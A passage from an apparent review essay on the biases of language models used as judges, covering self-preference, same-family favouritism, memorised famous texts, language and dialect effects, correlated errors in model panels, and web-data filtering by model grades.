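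GPT-5 also wrote the best programs in the group, so its faults may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the 209 tests that both GPT-5's programs and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to excuse its own failures (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8). Part of the remaining effect could arise because a model that misread the problem when writing a program misreads it the same way when judging, and so finds the program correct. It would then be just as lenient towards any other program with the same fault. Comparing only programs with the same fault, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers, would test this.

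Most of the other ratios were much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, Gemma 3 12B had 0.97, and Qwen3 235B had 0.83.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the two earlier explanations on nine judges, leaving out GPT-5 because they could not calculate its perplexities. To test predictability, they compared the judges' own texts with other texts in the same quarter of the perplexity range. Only the lowest quarter contained enough of the judges' own texts for a reliable result. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each text. The table gives the ratios for programs, for medical advice (HealthBench) and for simple instructions such as "no commas" (IFEval).

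| Test set | Lowest perplexity quarter | Judge recognised its text | Judge did not recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The result for programs is evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, because under it self-preference should have disappeared once the texts were about equally predictable. The evidence is weaker on the other two sets, where the ratios are close to 1. The matching was also rough, since a judge's own texts could still be the most predictable within the quarter.

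Recognition made a large difference for programs, but it may not have caused the leniency. If recognition were the whole explanation, a judge should treat programs it wrote but didn't recognise like anyone else's, with a ratio near 1, but the ratio was 0.72. Perhaps the judges tended to say they had written programs that looked correct to them and hadn't written those that looked faulty. The training experiment by Panickssery and colleagues is better evidence about cause, but it used summaries and much older models.

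HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall, they found that GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points too high on a 100-point scale. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with other models' answers. The five models came from all the families under test, so the majority verdict may reflect some of their preferences and hide part of the effect.

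More reasoning by the judge didn't reliably reduce self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval did not fall at higher reasoning effort, and Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models. Yang and colleagues instead had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased models they tested.

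### Judges from the same family

King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the model whose reviews it compared, because a judge may also favour text from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this effect in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi model families. They used two sizes of model from each family so that no judge read its own text.

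They kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available wins, counting ties as half, while the other three judges gave the same answers 42.1%, so Yi answers gained 7.6 points from having a Yi judge. Qwen answers gained about as much from a Qwen judge, rising from 54.4% to 62.0%. The gain was smallest for Llama, at 3.4 points, and largest for Gemma, at 8.4. Comparing a judge's verdicts on its own family with its verdicts on other families would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen's bias was 16 points and Yi's was slightly below zero, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

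The four judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties. Counting them as ties removes the effect of order, but also any family preference in those pairs, so the true gains could be larger.

Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, and other answers had a perplexity of about 4. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. Predictability may therefore explain much, but not all, of the preference. The analysis can't show that predictability caused any of it, because models from one family also tend to produce similar content and layout.

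Models can become related through training data even if different companies built them. Developers often use a strong model to write examples for training a smaller one, which then learns some of the strong model's habits. If the strong model later judges the smaller one, it may give higher marks for those habits, an effect called "preference leakage". Pombal and colleagues cite experiments by Li and colleagues (2025), in which judges favoured models trained on text that the judges had written. Checking whether a model is independent of its judge therefore requires knowing where its training examples came from as well as which company built it, but developers often don't publish the source of the examples.

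Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models showed self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data. Chen and colleagues present shared training data as a way to reduce the bias. But if the two models have come to write alike, each may favour the other's text almost as much as its own, in which case a third writer with a different style would be no better off.

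### Machine-written text against human text

Most of these experiments compare one model's text with another's, but a judge of manuscripts will often have to compare a person's writing with a machine's. Laurito and colleagues tested this more directly in *AI–AI bias* (2025) by having models choose between consumer products, research papers or films from short descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. The comparison with people helps check whether the machine's descriptions were simply better, but the group of people was small.

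This preference may depend on the kind of text. When the passages were unlabelled, the models in Haverals and Martin's experiment chose GPT-4's over Queneau's less often than people did. A plain product description and a bus story told as a sonnet call for different skills, and Queneau's book may have been familiar to the models from training.

A model that prefers its own report to a better one by a person makes the mistake that would most harm a human author whose manuscript competes with a machine's. That choice wouldn't establish self-preference in the strict sense, because the model may have failed to see what made the human report better. Asking the model to compare the human report with another model's report that is as weak as its own would help separate the two explanations.

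## Texts the judge has read before, and kinds it has seldom read

As with Queneau's book, any published writing used in a test may already be familiar to the models. A model might be able to recite a work word for word, or it might have learned only the plot, the characters and the author. It might also have learned the work's reputation from reviews, prize announcements and study guides. Reputation can influence a grade most directly, and recognising the author can be enough for it to do so.

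### Finding out what a model remembers

To test whether a model has memorized a text word for word, researchers give it the start of the text and compare its continuation with the original. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

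*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's memory of 571 works of fiction with a name cloze. The researchers took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, blanked out the name and asked GPT-4 to supply it. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right. Answering "Mary" every time would have been right for 0.6% of passages. GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98% of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 62% from *Pride and Prejudice*, but the averages for whole groups of books were much lower.

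| Books | Names GPT-4 supplied correctly |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4 scored higher on books whose sentences appear more often on the web. The rank correlation between its score for a book and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. For books in copyright, many of the matching pages were on the review site Goodreads or study sites such as Course Hero and LitCharts. A model that memorized lines from such pages was probably also trained on people's opinions of the book.

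Memory helped GPT-4 more with some tasks than with others. When Chang and colleagues asked it to guess a book's year of publication from a 250-word passage, it was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. It may have recognised the famous books and recalled their dates. They also asked it how much time passes within a passage, which encyclopedias don't record. The rank correlation with human answers was 0.50 for the best-known tenth and 0.27 for the least-known, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths. The verdict on a famous novel is in the training corpus, as its date is, so a model could recall it, even though grading is supposed to require reading, like the second task.

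Changing the words doesn't reliably hide a famous book from a model. In *OWL* (2025), Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues gave several models passages from 20 English novels and asked for the title and author. The models were right 63.8% of the time on average. The researchers then machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of these books. GPT-4o still named the book and author for 69.4% of the new translations, though it could fill in a missing name in only 6.3%. Character names survive translation and make the task easier, but the result shows that a model can identify a book from sentences it has never seen. Researchers sometimes reword test passages to guard against memorisation, as *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) does with passages from the web. Rewording prevents an exact match, but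 a model might still recognise a well-known book.

Models seem to remember much less about ordinary research articles. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers. When asked for the size of each paper's main effect, it never came within 0.2 of the published value on the standard scale, where 0.2 counts as a small effect. It could still have been able to identify the authors, as GPT-4o mini was for most of the articles that Howell and colleagues used.

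Wang and Zhou tested for the effect of reputation by having the model grade stories from their titles and authors alone. For the classics, the pulp stories and the machine-written stories, each group's average grade was within 0.09 points of its average based on the text. The classics led the machine-written stories by 1.19 points overall, so they must have led by about a point even when the model saw only titles and authors. Wang and Zhou argue that reputation can't explain the match, because the machine-written stories had none. But a model that gives unknown titles low grades by default would produce the same match. The title-only grades may also be a poor measure of reputation, because they put the classics, which include Chekhov and Kafka, at most about a third of a point above the pulp stories.

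### Famous passages and new imitations

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, compared famous passages with imitations that could not have been in any model's training data. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, first rated 30 texts, ranging from the openings of five celebrated novels to posts on an anonymous forum. In its reasoning, it named the author or work for four of the five novels and two of five pieces of literary journalism, but for none of the other 20 texts. The four novels it identified averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the fifth, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8.

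Moëll then wrote a new passage in the style of each novelist, with different characters and subjects. The table gives the scores from the first run.

| Author | Original | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Toni Morrison | 9 | 9 |
| Gabriel García Márquez | 10 | 8 |
| Virginia Woolf | 10 | 8 |
| Kazuo Ishiguro | 9 | 7 |
| James Baldwin | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 9.2 | 8.0 |

Over five further runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. In the familiarity equation, the 1.5-point gap is the difference in quality plus whatever recognition adds. If the imitations are one point worse, recognition adds half a point, and if they are 1.5 points worse, it adds nothing. Moëll accepts that the imitations are worse, but nobody has measured by how much. The individual scores don't settle whether recognition adds anything. Baldwin's passage, which the model didn't name, tied with its imitation, as one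 would expect if recognition raises scores. But Morrison's passage, which the model did name, also tied with its imitation.

The record of what the model recognised is weak too. Moëll read the reasoning from the first run and found no case where the model credited an imitation to a particular author. In the later runs, an automatic check flagged a passage as recognised if the reasoning contained certain cues, such as a character's name or the word "Nobel". A model could easily use that word while deciding whether an unfamiliar passage deserves the top grade. It could also recognise a passage without mentioning that it had.

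In a second experiment, Moëll made famous passages worse. Replacing their more sophisticated words with common ones lowered their scores by 0.41 points on average, while simplifying everything at once lowered them by 5.6. Moëll argues that a model relying purely on recognition would have kept the scores high. That follows only if the model could still recognise the passages. The opening of *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful", became "The house was bad", which is worse writing but also much harder to identify. The small drop from simpler words is also hard to interpret, because "124 was mean" still identifies the novel.

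### Designs that could separate fame from quality

A better experiment would use texts that are equally good but not equally well known. Moëll suggests testing accomplished writers outside the canon. Expert readers could match their work for quality with passages by famous writers, but the experts, like the model, would recognise the opening of *Beloved*. The famous writers' passages would have to be obscure enough that the experts didn't know them, and probes would have to confirm that the model did.

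A judge can't have memorised an admired author's unpublished work, but the style may still reveal who wrote it. Authors also tend to leave their weaker work unpublished. Books published after a model's training ends are easier to find. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) uses such books as unseen text and popular older ones as memorised text. This is a reasonable way to test a memory probe, but a judge might grade the two groups differently for many reasons besides fame.

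It would be cleaner to keep the text fixed and change what the judge knows. Suppose a new novel wins a major prize. An older version of a model finished training before the novel appeared, and a newer version finished after the prize. Before the announcement, experts rated several other new novels as equally good, but these attracted little attention. Both versions of the model now grade all the books without titles or authors:

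| | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning novel | 7.0 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| Other novels (average) | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |

In this invented example, the newer version grades everything 0.4 points higher, and the remaining 1.1 points estimate the effect of what it learned about the winner. With only one winner, the difference could be due to chance or to a quality the experts missed, so the experiment would need many books. A developer could also train one copy of a model on the novel's text, another on its reviews and a third on neither, then compare their grades to see whether memory of the text or of its reputation had the larger effect.

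Any such design has to confirm which texts the judge doesn't know. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, tested all six of its models on each of its stories. The researchers had each model try to identify the story from its first 300 words, fill in a missing name, continue a passage exactly, predict the ending and recall what it could from the title. They reviewed every suspicious answer by hand and found no real memory of the texts. An automatic check would have counted some answers as memorisation because a name was easy to guess or a script repeated the same heading at every scene.

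### Prize-winning novels as proof that a judge works

Without such checks, a judge's high scores for famous texts can be mistaken for proof that the judge works. *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2025) presents a scale for measuring how well language models write fiction. To build it, DeepSeek-V3 scored extracts from 4,000 popular Chinese web novels on eight qualities, such as sensory detail and consistent characters. To validate the scale, Lin and colleagues had the same model score the first ten chapters of 25 winners of the Mao Dun Literature Prize, one of China's highest awards for novels. The winners consistently scored high. Lin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scale agrees with human judgment.

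A judge that recognised either good fiction or famous books would give this result. Lin and colleagues did not test whether DeepSeek-V3 knew the winners. They scored some of the classics 11 times and found very little variation, but a judge relying on reputation would be just as stable. The prize winners also differ from web novels in style, so the model could have separated the two groups by genre without recognising any book. A stronger check would use novels that won the prize after the judge's training ended, alongside literary novels never nominated for it.

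A story doesn't have to be famous to score high on this scale, because new stories by the best language models scored about as well as the top web novels. But the prompt for those models listed the eight qualities the judge would score, and the human novelists had no such list.

### Memory as a measure of impact

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, propose measuring a paper's importance by how well language models remember it. They reason that people discuss important papers more, so those papers appear more often in training data and models remember them better. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. A paper's score is essentially the share of its questions that a model answers correctly, and the median across models had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the paper's citations in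 May 2026.

This relationship is weak. The best of the 17 models had an accuracy of 32% for papers with no citations and 42% for those with at least 500. Age may also explain part of the overall correlation, because older papers have had longer to collect both citations and mentions. The correlation was 0.06 among 2023 papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.19 among 2024 papers. Shen and colleagues emphasise the 2024 figure because those papers had hardly any citations for the models to memorise. But only 134 papers were from 2024, so the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

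Questions about authors distinguished highly cited papers best. Shen and colleagues concede that the measure may partly reflect how visible the authors are. This is more likely because the wrong answers were the names of other prominent researchers. A model that always picked the most familiar names would do well on papers by famous authors and badly on papers by unknown ones, without remembering any paper. The title questions have a different flaw, since the published template includes a paper's title in the question that asks which option is its title.

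The score therefore counts how often a paper, its topic and its authors appeared in the training data. It would be high for an influential paper, but also for a notorious one that many people had refuted. To get a model's opinion of a paper's quality, an assessor would need to remove the effect of this exposure. That is difficult when, as *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) observes, researchers usually give the model only a title and abstract to judge.

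### Answers in different languages

Some kinds of writing are rare in the training corpus. Languages allow an unusually clean test of how judges handle them, because a translation can keep the content of an answer while changing how familiar it is. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions translated by professionals into 14 languages. Seven model judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a right and a wrong answer to each question.

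When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain these differences, since the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which are more common on the web. The gaps between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

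Zhou and colleagues then paired an English answer with one in another language and told the judges to ignore the language. They measured the bias as

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

A judge that scores 85% when the English answer is right and 65% when the other answer is right has a 20-point preference for English. The judges favoured the English answer in most cases when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question.

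Low perplexity partly explains why judges favour their own writing, but it accounts for only some of their preference for certain languages over others. The difference in perplexity between two answers had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it alone explains roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Taking language into account as well as perplexity improved predictions of the judge's choice most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

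These estimates probably understate the importance of perplexity. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 fit each answer into the judge's usual phrasing, and they couldn't check the results by hand. The remaining effect may reflect poor understanding as well as a preference for English. On Yoruba and Swahili, some judges did little better than guessing even when both answers were in the same language.

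### Dialects, common words and unconventional prose

Dialects of English raise the same problem in a form an editor is more likely to meet. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which learn to predict people's choices during preference training, on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts below the mainstream versions.

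Part of the difficulty may be comprehension, since a judge that misreads a dialect can't assess what a writer has done with it. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on exam questions in several varieties of English. On MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English, the two varieties that caused the most trouble. Singaporean English also raised perplexity the most.

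Familiarity affects the scores of even single words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored individual words as replies to short prompts. More common words got significantly higher scores in all ten models when the prompt contained "best", and in seven of the ten when it contained "worst". Common words tend to be more positive, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for this. They compare it to the "mere-exposure effect", in which people come to like things they have met often.

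A preference for ordinary text can't fully explain how language models judge literature. Heilig's tests found that GPT-5 models gave high marks to strings of rare, literary-sounding words. When Moëll rewrote the opening of Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* in neutral prose, DeepSeek R1's score fell by 5.7 points, although neutral prose is presumably easier to predict. But DeepSeek R1 had recognised the original as Woolf's, and critics have praised that style for a century. An equally unconventional passage by an unknown writer would better test whether a judge can appreciate unfamiliar prose.

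## Whether several models make an independent panel

An editor who distrusts one model's taste can ask several models and combine their verdicts, as Philosophy Bear did with two Claude models. The mathematical case for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If nine judges each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but no more often than a single judge when they all make the same mistakes.

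Models from different companies differ in design and later training, but they learned from much of the same public text. Having different makers therefore doesn't establish that their errors are independent.

### Measuring shared errors

To measure how far judges share their errors, researchers need items that people have already judged. They mark each model right or wrong on every item and calculate the correlation between the marks of each pair of models. For example, two models that are each wrong on 30 of 100 items would both be wrong on about 9 if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 17, the correlation is 0.38.

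*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven families made the same errors. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli puts the comparable figure for human annotators at 5.8.

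All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. About half of the wrong verdicts on those pairs were false findings of contradiction. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best one. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But an editor can't tell which model is best without human labels, so a panel still protects against choosing a poor one. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

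Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another is very different from judging a novel, but Kohli found much the same on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies. The nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones on that task.

### Eight models review conference papers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested panels of models on 1,404 research articles submitted to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the eight models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. The researchers compared the models' judgments with recorded human judgments from four stages: the first reviews, the authors' replies, the reviewers' discussion, and the decision of the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

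Individually, the models did well. Their scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. By the formula for the effective number of judges, that result corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.24 to 0.33. (This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the human reviewers' errors are independent.)

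The eight reviews together also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Some of those omissions may be harmless, since people raise trivial or mistaken objections too. Newsroom America notes that the measure also doesn't count concerns that only the models raised.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Their shared errors persisted through the authors' replies and the final decision.

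In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine went against the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from machine-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. In one case, all nine voted to accept a rejected paper after reading the machine reviews, but most voted to reject it after reading the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews, though, because the real area chairs had read them before deciding. A model given the same reviews would tend to reach the same decision even if the machine reviews were just as good.

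Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that highlighted missed weaknesses, and instructions that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores.

A remedy could make the models' scores more varied without making their average more accurate. Suppose eight models give a paper a 7, and it deserves a 5. Telling them not to conform may lead some to answer 6 and others 8. But the instruction gives them no new information about the paper, so the average may well stay at 7.

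Choosing models that seem very different has a similar weakness. Models can differ in harshness as much as the four in Hamroun's test did and still rank the articles in the same wrong order.

### Agreement without human readers

Researchers who have no human verdicts sometimes treat agreement between models as evidence that the models are right. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate literary sentences from English into Chinese and used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the results. Bilingual readers with literary expertise are scarce and expensive, so the researchers checked the grades by comparing four model judges with one another.

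The judges agreed 88.9% of the time about which of two translation systems was better. On 12,000 individual translations, they agreed moderately, with Kendall's tau between 0.36 and 0.62. (Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.) Lin, Zhu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 and human raters had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.38 in earlier work. They conclude that their evaluation captures "genuine quality distinctions".

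That conclusion doesn't follow, because if the four judges share a mistaken preference, they will agree with each other more than any of them agrees with people. The 88.9% also comes from only six systems, which the researchers chose to cover different levels of performance, so some comparisons were probably easy. One of the four judges, Qwen3-235B, had produced the training examples for the researchers' own translation models.

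*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the human verdicts that the translation study lacked. In it, 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared literature reviews (surveys of the research on a topic) without knowing which drafts were written by people and which by AI systems. Each expert judged topics in their own area and answered five questions about each pair of drafts. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, then answered the same questions. The table shows how often the judges agreed.

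| Question | Two experts | Two models | Qwen and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Suggestions for research | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

The last column counts half a point whenever the experts had no preference, which pulls its figures towards 50%. The experts barely agreed with each other on support for claims and suggestions for research, so a model's disagreement with them on these is weak evidence of a mistake. The clearest result is on overall usefulness, where the experts mostly agreed with each other and so did the models, but the two groups often reached different views. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared preference for fluency and polish, though they didn't test that explanation by changing the drafts.

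Qwen and the experts disagreed mostly about the human drafts. The experts ranked these first for overall usefulness, ahead of all nine AI systems, which won only 23% of their decisive matches against the human drafts. Qwen ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, but it put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did. Based on the published ratings, the rank correlation between Qwen and the experts is 0.97 for the nine systems alone and 0.64 with the human drafts included. Zhao and colleagues report a lower correlation, 0.47, for the full ranking.

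The judges in the translation study compared only machine translations, so they may be right, but their agreement doesn't show that they are. Having bilingual readers grade a few hundred of the sentences would be a much better check than adding a fifth model.

Qwen's verdicts did improve when Zhao and colleagues gave it similar comparisons that experts had already judged, together with research suggestions from human drafts. Its rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. A judge that learns from experts this way may also learn their prejudices, and the researchers warn that it could favour fashionable topics and conventional styles.

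### Estimating what models share besides quality

Two models could also agree with each other more than two people do because their scores contain less random noise. If the scores of models and people have nothing in common except the quality of the papers, then

correlation between a model and a person = √(correlation between two models × correlation between two people)

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports all three correlations for 60 submissions to the ICLR conference. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, and the scores of two human reviewers correlated at 0.14. The formula predicts a correlation of √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26, between a model and a person. The actual correlation was 0.15, which suggests that the two models shared something that the human reviewers didn't.

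The evidence is weak, however. GPT-5.1's correlation with people was 0.26, exactly as predicted, and only Claude's, at 0.12, was lower than predicted. With 60 papers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design had more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

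Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure also takes into account agreement on correct answers and the probabilities models give each option.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them can still be more accurate than a panel of weaker ones, but the mistakes that remain are harder to remove by voting. Part of the similarity between the models' errors may come from the questions. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may prefer the closer ones. A few of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key.

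Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that question difficulty explains most shared failures. On 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.50. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.02. A later test on ten models still found a small positive link between models from different families (0.07). The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that built them, so choosing one model from each company doesn't necessarily make a panel more independent.

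Kohli also adjusted for difficulty but found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of sentences. Kohli counted a sentence pair as hard if the human annotators disagreed about it, whereas adjustments of the kind Zinner used estimate a question's difficulty from how models performed on it. If nearly all models give the same wrong answer to an easy question, that method will classify the question as hard and remove the shared error from the result.

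In an essay competition, human readers can correct the models' mistake when an essay is hard only for models to judge, perhaps because it is written in a dialect that is rare in their training data. If the essay is hard for everyone to judge, human readers will struggle with it too.

### Finding faults and adding people

A panel of models is more useful for finding errors than for giving scores. In the astrophysics part of *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, six reviewing systems looked for planted errors. The correlation in which errors each pair of systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For two of the best systems, it was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers, so their successes on those errors were almost independent.

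If two systems each find 60% of the errors, and their successes have a correlation of 0.27, together they will find about 78%. An error reaches the editor's list if either system finds it, whereas an average score improves only if the judges' mistakes cancel out. The combined list will also contain both systems' false alarms.

Human reviewers seldom raise exactly the same point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared 19,901 pairs of criticisms that different human reviewers made of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Only 0.5% of the pairs had the same target, made the same criticism and cited the same evidence. At that rate, two reviewers who each make ten criticisms per paper would share about one point in every two papers. People can also add to models' lists of criticisms, since the eight models that Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested missed at least a third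 of the weaknesses that people raised.

For scores, the figures from Wei, Mueller and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much one person would add to a panel of models. If the eight models are worth 2.4 human reviewers, and the person's errors are independent of theirs, the best weighted average of all nine scores is worth 3.4. Adding eight more models instead would raise the total only to about 2.7. In practice, a person would probably add less, because people share some of the models' preferences, such as favoring prestigious universities, and less still if they read the models' reviews before scoring the paper.

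## Training experiments: when verdicts decide what models learn

Most studies of model judges compare one set of verdicts with another. But developers also use judges' verdicts to train new language models, so researchers can test a judge by what those models learn. If a judge chooses the web pages a model learns from, researchers can train one model on the chosen pages and another on unselected pages, then give both an exam with an answer key. Researchers don't have to agree on whether any particular page was good to make this comparison. If a judge instead scores a model's answers during training, the model tries a huge number of answers and can find weaknesses in the judge that no fixed set of test items would reveal.

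### Filtering the web with a judge's grades

The best-known public filter of this kind is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built from a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. They worked in four steps:

1. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
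2. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict Llama's grades, because running the large model on every page would have cost too much.
3. The classifier graded the whole collection, and the researchers dropped every page with a grade below 3. About 9% of the text remained.
4. They trained two identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one with the filter and one without.

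The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing would give about 25% on both. The researchers could check the classifier in step 2 only against Llama's own grades, so the exams in step 4 served as the independent check.

Later work extended the method to other languages. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had people grade 511 pages and used these grades to choose three judges, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They trained a small classifier on each judge's grades in 35 European languages, and kept only pages that all three classifiers ranked highly. They then trained models of 2 billion parameters in 13 of the languages. The stricter version of their filter kept 16% less text than a filter based on hand-written rules and improved test results by about 7%. A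 looser version kept 5% more text than the rules and still improved results by more than 4%. The classifiers also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese without further training.

The three classifiers ranked pages very similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87, even though Gemma's gave higher grades than Llama's. This agreement is less impressive because all three used the same underlying model to turn each page into numbers.

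Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, tested how strict such a filter should be. They had a Mistral model grade 1.4 million German pages and trained a classifier on the grades. They then trained separate language models on pages with different minimum grades, using 20 billion tokens for each. A minimum of 1 was no better than no minimum. A minimum of 2 gave better test scores, and the pages it excluded were often advertisements, activity logs and lists of links. Raising the minimum to 3 brought no further gain.

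### What better test scores prove

The models in the FineWeb-Edu comparison differed only in their training pages, so the pages must have caused the better scores. The judge's grades therefore contained information about which pages help a small model answer exam questions. But the scores reflect the average effect of a very large number of pages, so they don't show that any particular rejected page was bad. A good film review, for example, may be rejected because it has no educational value.

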